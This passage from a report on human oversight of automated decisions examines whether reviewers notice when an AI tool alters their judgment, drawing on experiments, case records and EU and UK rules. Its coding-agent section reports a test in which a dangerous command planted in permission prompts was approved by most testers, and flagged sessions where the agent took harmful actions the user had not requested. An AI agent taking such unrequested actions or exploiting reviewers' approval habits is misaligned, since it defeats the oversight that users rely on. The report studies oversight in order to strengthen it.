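The table separates the kinds of evidence because a controller who accepts a colleague's workable solution has not made the same mistake as a cadet who accepts a wrong identification. Each d value is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants. The cadet study reports the intervals for its two rates, and the other intervals were calculated from published statistics and counts.

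| Evidence | Participants | Result | Effect size and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional's own decision swapped | No study with a known detection rate | | |
| Own solution presented as a machine's, Westin | 16 controllers | Accepted 75.0% of their own, 56.6% of colleagues' | 18 points (6 to 30), d = 0.8 |
| Wrong AI labels, effective drug, Vinas and colleagues | 105 physicians | Treated 89.3% of "highly sensitive" patients, 55.7% of others | 34 points (26 to 41), d = 0.91 |
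| | | Rated the drug 69.5 and 51 (correct: 50 for both) | 18.5 points (13 to 24), d = 0.70 |
| Wrong AI labels, useless drug, same paper | 118 physicians | Treated 78.3% and 36.8% | 41.5 points (34 to 49), d = 0.95 |
| | | Rated the drug 67.6 and 47.2 (correct: 0 for both) | 20 points (15 to 26), d = 0.69 |
| Wrong AI identification, Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Followed it in 8.3% of rounds | 4.4% to 12.1% |
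| | 702 civilians | Followed it in 18.2% of rounds | 15.0% to 21.3%; cadets' odds were 0.39 times as high (0.19 to 0.81) |
| Same conflict four times, Westin and colleagues | 14 controllers and trainees | 10 used the same broad solution every time | 71% (45% to 88%) |
| Same X-ray twice, Garland | Experienced radiologists | Disagreed with themselves 20% of the time | |

Only the cadet study reports anything close to a catch rate. Cadets did not switch to the wrong answer in about 92 percent of the rounds with wrong AI advice, but that figure includes rounds in which they were already wrong and the AI agreed with them.

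### Firmer judgments, routine and confidence

Expertise could help an overseer notice a substitution by giving her a firmer judgment to compare it with. The cadets fit this idea, since they were much better than the public at identifying aircraft and much harder to mislead. Within the study, though, people with higher practice scores were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. This is at most weak evidence against the idea, because five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, but other explanations remain possible.

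Answering before seeing the advice may have mattered more than training. In the aircraft study, even the untrained public followed wrong advice in only 18 percent of rounds, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants followed 73 percent of the wrong answers they got from a chatbot. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the chatbot's wrong answers were especially tempting. But everyone in the aircraft study had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, unlike the chatbot users. It would be well worth running an experiment that randomly assigned professionals to answer before or after seeing the advice. Until then, the comparison modestly supports having referees note their own view before they see the AI's.

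The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested, while the public barely distinguished between the two. This habit is useful if the description is accurate, but if an agency wrongly tells its staff that a tool is well tested, the most conscientious of them may be the most easily misled.

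Professional training can have a similar drawback. Vinas and colleagues point out that most physicians learn to work within established classifications and protocols, and to depart from them only for a strong reason. That is sensible when somebody has tested the protocol properly, since a clinical trial includes far more patients than one doctor sees. But it also makes doctors more likely to accept a bad classification at first. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with research training might be quicker to test a label against outcomes, but their experiments didn't compare specialties in this way.

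A confident expert may be well protected against a tool that disagrees with her but poorly protected against one that shares her mistake. In online experiments with British family doctors, those who were surer of their first diagnosis were less likely to change it when they read new but ambiguous details about the patient. Such doctors ought to be good at noticing a record that contradicts them. But the experiments also hinted that doctors tended to ask for less information and become more certain after a supposed decision aid listed their own first diagnosis among its suggestions.

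The effect of routine is harder to assess because none of these studies compared professionals early and late in a long run of similar cases. Westin found experienced controllers slightly more consistent than trainees in their broad approach to a conflict, which should make a changed outcome easier to spot. But a referee who has decided three hundred appeals about shift changes may not remember which she allowed, especially if the cases were much alike.

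How much a referee's expertise helps may depend mostly on whether a single case contains the evidence of a mistake. The cadets could check the AI's answer against the picture in front of them, whereas the physicians could find the error only by comparing recovery rates across dozens of patients. A referee who was at the hearing has a good chance of noticing if a draft misquotes the warehouse worker. But if the tool is slightly too harsh on everyone who quits over a change of shift, she could find the error only by comparing many cases, so her office would have to add up the outcomes for her.

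## Records from review systems in use

Most offices where staff review a tool's output can at least count how often the staff overrule it. There are fairly good public records for four systems: an AI coding agent, an American insurer's claim denials, a Spanish police risk score and a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. Only the coding agent is a recent AI system. The other three use older formulas or simple matching, and the key figures date from 2014 to 2022, but their reviewers had much the same task as Nevada's referees.

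### What a low overrule rate can mean

Suppose Nevada's referees overrule 5 percent of the tool's drafts. The tool may be right the other 95 percent of the time. The referees may also be deciding each case themselves and reaching the same result, possibly with the same mistakes, or they may be signing the drafts without reading them.

As before, let p be the share of drafts that are right, and w and r the shares of wrong and right drafts that referees overrule. Then

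overrule rate = (1 − p)w + pr

The table gives three invented offices, each with 1,000 drafts and 50 overrules. An agency that counts only overrules doesn't know any of the quantities in the three right-hand columns. The last column again assumes that when referees overrule a draft, they correct it if it was wrong and introduce an error if it was right.

| Office | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts overruled | Right drafts overruled | Overrule rate | Detection rate | Wrong rulings after review |
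|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 40 | 5% | 100% | 40 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 0 | 5% | 50% | 50 |
| C | 100 | 5 | 45 | 5% | 5% | 140 |

Referees in office C do no better than if they picked drafts at random. Those in office A catch every mistake but still do more harm than good, because the tool makes so few mistakes. Office B is the only one where human review improves the results.

Even the detection rate doesn't show how much thought went into the approvals. The referees in office B might have studied all 1,000 files and agreed with the tool on the 50 mistakes they let through, or they might have studied half the files and signed the rest unread.

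### Coding agents and a planted command

Claude Code is a program in which an AI model writes and runs software on a user's computer. In manual mode, which was the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans until August 2026, it asks permission before running many commands. Users can check the command, the conversation and their own files before answering. They approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably routine, so that figure alone is little evidence of whether users notice when the AI has substituted its judgment for theirs.

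However, users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, so they are willing to refuse it. A user generally knows what she wants built and can compare a plan with that, but she may have no opinion about an individual command. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for changes, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

Anthropic also directly tested whether people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that had no effect if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

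Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. That looks like an effect of habit, although people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

The approval rate could not have revealed this weakness. If one real command in a thousand were dangerous, the approval rates of a user who refused every dangerous command and a user who refused 13.6 percent of them would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

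People may be more careful with their own work than these testers were. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some, like the silent participants in Tübingen, may have noticed the command and assumed it was part of the study. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated checker.

Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the checker. Users could choose either mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

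### Insurance denials signed in batches

Sometimes reviewers spend so little time on each case that the overrule rate is almost irrelevant. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the health insurer Cigna. A program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it. If they didn't match, the program marked the claim for denial, and company doctors signed the denials in batches.

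According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Cigna's dashboards at the time allowed four minutes for a prior authorization (a request for approval before treatment), according to a later ProPublica report reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. At that rate, the 121,000 denials would have taken about four years of full-time work.

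ProPublica doesn't report how often doctors overruled the system, but even a high rate wouldn't show that they had checked patients' files, because nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds. A doctor who trusted the list might say there was nothing else to check, but then she was approving a general rule rather than making a judgment about the patient. Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and declined to give details.

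One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and Cigna paid only after an outside doctor reviewed the medical record and found the test necessary. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals would seldom expose such mistakes.

### A risk score that police can only raise

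In most of Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police use a system called VioGén to assess her risk of further violence. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes the version in use in 2022. An officer interviewed the woman and filled in a form with 35 risk indicators. The officer could also consult witnesses, the suspect and medical reports. A formula then produced one of five ratings, which determined the police protection she received. Officers could raise the rating but not lower it. By July 2022, police had made more than 5.4 million assessments.

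Officers left VioGén's rating unchanged 95 percent of the time in a 2014 study cited in Eticas' outside audit, *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022). The system has changed a good deal since then. In 2019, the interior ministry added a scale that automatically raises some low ratings when it detects a high risk of homicide, so officers may now have less reason to raise them by hand.

*Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) describes a later round of changes. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the ministry is now preparing another protocol. The system has 106,992 active cases (Elia, 2026, *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*). There seems to be no recent overrule rate for these cases.

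Even in 2014, the remaining 5 percent would have left out much of the disagreement between officers and the formula. An officer who thought a rating was too high could do nothing about it. One who thought a woman was in danger could influence the rating while filling in the form, because nearly every item calls for judgment, two officers told Martínez Garay's team. For example, the officer has to decide whether a man is excessively jealous. If the officer answered a few such questions more severely and then accepted the higher rating, the records would show no overrule.

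Five percent might also be enough. Martínez Garay discusses a 2016 study that followed 407 cases for three months. Of the 211 women with the lowest rating, three made a new complaint, compared with 17 of the 196 women with higher ratings. An officer with perfect foresight would therefore have needed to raise very few of the lowest ratings. But not every woman reports new violence, and police protection may have prevented some of it, so the study can't show how many ratings were too low.

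Eticas also found that officers raised ratings less often when they felt overworked, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database. This suggests that agreement wasn't the only reason officers left ratings unchanged. They may have checked less carefully when overworked, or they may have noticed that a rating was too low and left it because raising it would create more work.

Fear of blame might also discourage officers from overriding the algorithm. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that public employees who contradict an algorithm have to justify themselves in writing and take the blame if things go wrong, while those who follow it can blame the system. This explains reluctance to lower a score better than reluctance to raise one, because a Spanish officer who raises a rating gives the woman more protection, which should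 also be safer for the officer's career.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes Lobna Hemid, whom the VioGén software rated as low risk in Madrid in 2022. Police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. A record that police accepted the rating doesn't show whether they had weighed her answers to their questions and agreed with it or had deferred to the software.

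### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Experienced staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better when their tool went wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, they began using a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 using administrative records about the family. The tool flagged calls with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

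Some of the tool's database queries then began wrongly returning zeros, so the screen displayed the wrong score for some families, though the errors were usually small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, up to December 2017, and leave out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

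Workers investigated 66 percent of the calls flagged for mandatory investigation and overruled the rest, even though overruling a flag required a supervisor's approval. When the flag was wrong, they investigated 57 percent of the calls.

Workers were even better at handling scores that were too low. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. When a call should have had a mandatory flag, they were about equally likely to investigate it no matter how low the displayed score was.

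The investigation results suggest that the workers had chosen well. Among investigated families with displayed scores in the same range, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were underestimated, but only 15 percent of the others.

This is good evidence that trained staff can resist wrong outputs in real cases, where a mistake could leave a child in danger. There are still reasons for caution:

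- Workers investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged calls. Before the tool arrived, they had investigated 58 percent of the calls that would have deserved a flag, so a wrong flag still brought about as much scrutiny as a truly high-risk family used to get.
- The fault didn't affect families at random. Those with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in ways that made their cases easier to judge.
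- Some recalculated scores may include facts that emerged after the call, such as a change in who was thought to be the perpetrator. An investigation could itself have brought such facts to light, making the decision to investigate look wiser than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these changes to have had less effect on the scores than the faulty queries.

The workers probably didn't discover the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have if the screen had shown the facts behind each score. But workers could hear the caller's account and look up the family's history in the county's records, which still had the correct information. A worker who found several earlier reports about a family could decide to investigate without asking why the score was only 4. She might have thought the score looked odd or paid it no attention.

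So a reviewer can make the right decision without noticing that the tool is wrong. That protects the child in that case but leaves the fault in place for the next call, when the records may be thinner or the worker less experienced. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and question whether people hired later would do as well. Nevada's current referees have the same advantage because they used to write the rulings themselves, but their successors may not.

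### What further records would show

| System and source | Decisions | Overrule rate | Time per decision | What reviewers had besides the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, Anthropic, 2026 | Total prompts unpublished; 1,053 in the test | 3% of prompts; 13.6% of planted dangerous commands | Unpublished | The conversation and project files |
| Insurance denials, ProPublica, 2022 data | Over 300,000 in two months | Unknown | 1.2 seconds | No patient file, according to former staff |
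| Police risk score, Eticas, 2014 figure | Over 5.4 million by July 2022 | 5%, upward only | Unknown | The woman's account and sometimes other evidence |
| Child-welfare hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2015–2017 data | 11,802 calls | 34% of mandatory flags; 43% of wrong ones | Unpublished | The call and the county's records |

An agency could find out much more by mixing test drafts into the referees' work, some with known mistakes and others that experts had checked and found correct. It could then measure how many mistakes referees catch and how often they reject good work. The agency would have to stop the test rulings from taking effect and keep them rare, because referees who saw them often would start looking for them.

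To learn how often referees agree with the tool independently, which test drafts wouldn't show, the agency could have them decide a random tenth of their cases without seeing the tool's draft. If their outcomes matched the hidden drafts 80 percent of the time, but they approved the outcome in 97 percent of the drafts they saw, then seeing the draft would have raised agreement by 17 percentage points. That would be direct evidence that the tool's judgment was replacing theirs, even in cases with no single right answer.

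A log of which files each referee opened, and for how long, would be cheaper. It could expose a practice like Cigna's, but a file can stay open for ten minutes without anyone reading it.

A second opinion from someone with more information would also help. In Spain, forensic doctors can reassess a woman's risk using the same form and their own examination, but Martínez Garay counts only 117 such assessments in the year to March 2022. Judges request them mainly in doubtful or serious cases, so a fair test of the police ratings would need a random sample.

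None of this would show whether reviewers notice when a tool is malfunctioning. Allegheny County could have learned that by giving workers a button to report a score that looked wrong, whatever they decided about the call. A cluster of reports about families with long histories and low scores might also have led someone to the faulty queries sooner.

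## What legal rules and company claims assume about human review

The main European and British rules on human review cover the reviewer's powers and working conditions. They don't require an office to run tests like these, and they don't set a minimum share of an AI system's mistakes, or of its substitutions, that the reviewer must catch.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so these duties would probably apply to a European version of Nevada's tool.

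The European Commission's current text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, detect malfunctions, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

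These rules for high-risk AI systems do not bind anyone yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

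The Act's definition of automation bias is a little broader than the usual one in psychology, because it covers a referee who relies on a draft automatically even when the draft contains no mistake. But the Act only requires helping her stay aware of this tendency, and general warnings about AI's influence had little effect in the experiments on AI drafting.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them caught 13.6 percent of wrong matches (the rate at which testers refused Anthropic's planted commands), two people working independently would catch about 25 percent. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because both would be looking at the same persuasive match. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate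 for police, border, migration and asylum work. The second person can judge only whether the match is right. She wouldn't know if software had altered the first person's decision, because she didn't make that decision herself.

### Data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions "based solely" on automated processing that significantly affect someone. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

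So an organization can avoid these restrictions by adding a reviewer. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, notes that under the similar British rules, human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated and is a compliance task in its own right.

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines that warn organizations against "fabricating human involvement" to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

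The EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. According to a summary in a Staten-Generaal (Dutch parliament) document, a decision counts as automated if the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated score, even when a person makes the final decision. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to depending on whose judgment decided the case. An agency could investigate that by comparing referees' unaided rulings with hidden drafts, as suggested earlier.

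Article 22 may still change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, describes an early compromise text in which member states dropped a proposal to weaken the article. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026 but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

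Britain now has its own definition of a solely automated decision, which is one that involves "no meaningful human involvement". In draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, says the reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. She should review every decision, because spot checks leave some people without any review, and the organization should record how she was involved. The guidance isn't final. In *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, the ICO still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming".

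In its 2025 guidance, the Dutch data protection authority tells reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The evidence supports this advice better, since information that their tool didn't use probably helped Allegheny County's hotline workers when its scores were wrong.

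### What the rules and claims take for granted

In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. CNIL, the French regulator that passed on the drivers' complaint, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in those decisions. Uber responded that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Both statements could be accurate if, for example, people review some accounts only after drivers complain.

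Nevada's statement that referees keep full authority over every decision is stronger because it puts a person in every case. But it could be true even if no referee ever noticed a substitution. The authority protects the warehouse worker only if his referee forms a judgment, notices when the AI's judgment has replaced it, and reports this or corrects the ruling.

| Rule or claim | She forms a judgment | She would notice a substitution | She would report it |
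|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Taken for granted | Supported through design and awareness of bias, but with no required catch rate | She must have the power to override; whether she would use it is taken for granted |
| GDPR Article 22, with the SCHUFA ruling | Tested in part: the outcome must not depend mainly on the score | Taken for granted | Taken for granted |
| ICO draft guidance | Tested in part: she must assess every decision, and the organization should record how | Training required, result taken for granted | She must have authority; whether she would use it is taken for granted |
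| Uber: policies include human reviews | Taken for granted | Taken for granted | Taken for granted |
| Nevada: referees keep full authority | Taken for granted | Taken for granted | Authority stated, use taken for granted |

Regulators know that reviewers can be unreliable. The EDPS calls it a myth that automation doesn't influence human judgment, according to Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025). Its checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026) calls for clearly defined and documented oversight, with training and technical safeguards. These are sensible conditions for noticing when AI has substituted its judgment for a reviewer's, but an office could meet all of them without finding out whether its reviewers notice.

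The ICO's earlier advice paid more attention to whether reviewers would be willing to disagree with the system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) relays the ICO's view that reviewers should feel confident that they can override the system without penalty. The ICO also wanted organizations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. But a reviewer would probably show this by giving reasons, which are weak evidence that she made the decision herself.

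Some organizations may not know that their human review falls short. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that European regulators have chosen the same subject for joint enforcement in 2027.

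*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer can't in practice exercise independent judgment. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to do so. Such a test would expose a practice like Cigna's 1.2-second denials, but not a case where a well-trained referee has plenty of time and still misses a changed finding.

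### The case for keeping a reviewer

Even a reviewer who misses most substitutions may be worth having. *Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, identifies three arguments for human oversight: people can correct errors and bias, answer for a decision when software can't, and bring empathy and an understanding of individual circumstances. Only the first argument depends heavily on the reviewer catching the tool's mistakes.

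A human referee gives the warehouse worker someone to hold to account. A court can question the referee, and her employer can discipline her if she signs rulings without reading them. But the agency may then blame her for mistakes she had little chance of catching. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS warns organizations not to use a human reviewer to deflect accountability. An agency that chooses the tool and gives the referee ten minutes per file should answer for the mistakes she predictably misses.

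The right to appeal may be the best reason to keep people involved, because it brings in someone else who can notice an error. If a draft leaves out the worker's sick child, the referee may not notice, but the worker will if he gets an explanation of the ruling. He also needs someone with the power to change the result. Ideally, that person should decide the case before seeing the tool's draft, or she may overlook the same omission the referee did.

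Appeals have limits, though. Cigna expected few patients to challenge a denial. Nevada's referees already hear appeals, so if the tool weakens their judgment, appeals become less likely to correct earlier mistakes.

Reviewers may also catch the worst errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44 percent of the errors and disagreed with 10 percent of the correct ratings. Their catch rate was 29 percent for errors of two points, 41 percent for three and 55 percent for four. That is useful, but by the formula used earlier, replacing every rating the experts disagreed with would improve on the AI only if fewer than about 81 percent of its ratings were right.

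Another experiment, described in Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova's *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs, found the opposite pattern. In it, 292 students predicted other people's math test results from short profiles, and could get a recommendation from a statistical model or from other people. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes. The students had only a short profile for judging whether an estimate was far off, whereas the teaching experts were judging material in their own field.

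Even a low catch rate can expose a fault that affects many cases. Suppose software alters 100 rulings and each has an independent 5 percent chance of drawing a report. The chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

An office with no human readers would lose this chance of catching altered rulings, unless it had another check. But at that rate it takes an average of 20 altered rulings to get the first report, and the report helps only if someone treats it as evidence about the software.

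Weak review also does harm by making people more willing to use the tool. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, 66 percent of students chose the model over an equally accurate human when they had to accept the recommendation as it stood. Letting them adjust the recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident, although their adjustments made the estimates less accurate. An agency might similarly buy a tool it would have rejected if it had known how little its reviewers would catch.

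Human review is probably weakest when an AI agent takes many steps before anyone checks its work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone and need to supervise it while it works.

### Practical measures and their evidence

No study appears to have tested any of the following measures on professionals whose decisions an AI system had altered. Some of these measures have support from related experiments, while others are only inferences from laboratory work.

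| Measure | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment before the AI output appears | People who answered first resisted wrong advice fairly well | Indirect support; order not tested |
| Keep a tamper-evident copy | People often blame themselves for a mismatch | Inferred from laboratory work |
| Display both versions side by side | People comparing ballots with a list missed 3 of 224 changes | Good support for simple choices, outside AI |
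| Ask "is this your decision?" | People report more swaps under later questioning | Inferred from laboratory work |
| Make objections easy | Some people notice swaps but say nothing | Inferred from laboratory work |
| Plant test swaps | Researchers have measured detection this way | Good support as a measurement, not as a remedy |

The experts in *EduPanel* recorded their own ratings before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them. When the AI's rating was a planted error, they revised 21 percent of their ratings, and only 17 percent of those revisions were misdirected, or about 11 of 312 ratings. Like the aircraft experiment, this doesn't show how the same people would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first.

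Benk and Miller compared AI tools that did and didn't make a recommendation. They asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. People who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people with no AI, with thresholds (c) lower by 0.19 to 0.34. People who could explore the evidence with AI but saw no recommendation had a threshold only 0.09 lower than people with no AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

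Benk and Miller conclude that exploring evidence without a recommendation keeps people's standards stable. It probably helps, but the 95 percent interval for that group's shift runs from about 0.21 lower to 0.03 higher, so the experiment can't rule out a shift as large as the one from a plain recommendation. People also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but a recommendation lowered their threshold just as much.

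*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, also lists a judgment made before seeing the machine's output as one condition for effective review, and proposes tracking how often reviewers disagree with the machine. An office that has referees record a judgment first should have them note key findings as well as the outcome. A note that reads only "allow" won't reveal that the tool's draft has changed the account of the employer's evidence. The ICO's draft advice to record how a person was involved doesn't go this far, since a referee could write that record after reading the tool's draft.

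A log is tamper-evident if nobody can change an entry without leaving a trace. One common method stores a short code with each entry, calculated from its text and the code before it, so the codes no longer match if someone changes an old entry. If the referee's decision is recorded in such a log, software could compare her "allow" with the final "deny" and hold the ruling until she confirms the change. This works only if whoever can alter rulings doesn't also control the log, and it can protect only what she wrote down.

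The ballot experiment involved names on a list, which are much easier to compare side by side than two versions of a prose text. Software could highlight where a ruling contradicts the referee's notes, but it might miss a contradiction, and she might come to rely on the highlighting.

In the lineup experiments, later questions raised detection but also hinted strongly at the swaps. The direct question "Is this your decision?" gives a much weaker hint, but if it appeared on every ruling, referees might soon click "yes" without thinking. An open question asked before the ruling appears would be harder to answer automatically. "Is this your decision?" also has no clear answer when a referee has approved an AI draft, because approving it made it hers in one sense.

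A button is unlikely to be enough to make objecting easy, since few students in Marchant and colleagues' first experiment used theirs at the first swap. A referee also needs to know that nobody else may change her findings, and she needs protection from criticism if she raises a false alarm.

### How many planted swaps a reviewer must catch

Suppose an agency wants to show that a referee reports more than 90 percent of altered rulings. It alters copies of her past rulings, shows them to her as the originals and counts how many she reports. If her true detection rate were exactly 90 percent, and each swap were an independent test, her chance of catching every one of *n* swaps would be 0.9ⁿ. For 28 and 29 swaps, that gives

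0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

A reviewer who catches 90 percent of swaps has less than a 5 percent chance of catching 29 in a row, and 29 is the shortest run for which this is true. If the referee catches 29 in a row, the agency can say with 95 percent confidence that she catches more than 90 percent of swaps. If the agency decides in advance to allow one miss, it needs 46 swaps.

Many good referees would fail this test. A referee who catches 95 percent of swaps has only a 23 percent chance of catching 29 in a row, and even one who catches 99 percent has a 75 percent chance. The test would also take almost a year and a half if the agency altered one ruling in 50 and the referee reviewed 20 a week.

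An agency can identify a poor reviewer much more quickly. A reviewer whose true detection rate is 90 percent would miss three or more of the first five swaps less than 1 percent of the time, so an agency that saw that many misses would have good reason to act at once.

Catching every altered ruling means little without a count of false alarms, because a referee who objected to every file would also catch them all. The agency therefore has to include unaltered rulings and check how many the referee accepts. It also has to test different kinds of change separately, because a referee who catches 29 reversed outcomes might still miss a single reworded finding.

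The agency can't save time by pooling its staff's test results. If 20 referees have 29 swaps each, and 19 catch everything while one reports nothing, the office catches 551 of 580 swaps, or 95 percent, and comfortably passes a test for the group. But a worker whose case goes to the referee who reported nothing has no protection. This is a realistic worry because ten participants in Tübingen reported nothing.

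When software filters what reviewers see, the agency also has to test the whole process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI monitors do most of the checking of AI agents' research work, and that less than 0.01 percent of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. It proposes planting flaws and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. If monitors sent 80 percent of the flaws to reviewers and the reviewers recognized 90 percent of those, the process would catch 72 percent, less than a test of the reviewers alone would suggest.

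Telling reviewers about a test changes what it measures. In the Lund online experiment, people told to look for swaps missed less than half as many as people who weren't. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checking financial figures also looked up more of them when told truthfully that more drafts contained errors, though the paper does not draw conclusions about people from this.

An agency might welcome this extra vigilance. If it announced it would keep planting swaps indefinitely, its referees might check every file more carefully. But the catch rate would hold only as long as the tests continued and the referees couldn't tell test files from real ones. Some might also notice a real alteration and dismiss it as another test, as most of the silent participants in Tübingen did with their swaps. The agency would have to tell referees to report every change, even those they think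 are tests.

Keeping the program secret doesn't solve the problem for long, because a referee who catches one swap will probably start looking for others, and by the twenty-ninth she is no longer working as she did before the first. Only the first swap shows how she behaves when she suspects nothing, so the agency gets one such test from each referee. With 20 referees, it could roughly estimate how many alterations the office catches in ordinary work, but it wouldn't know which referees to rely on.
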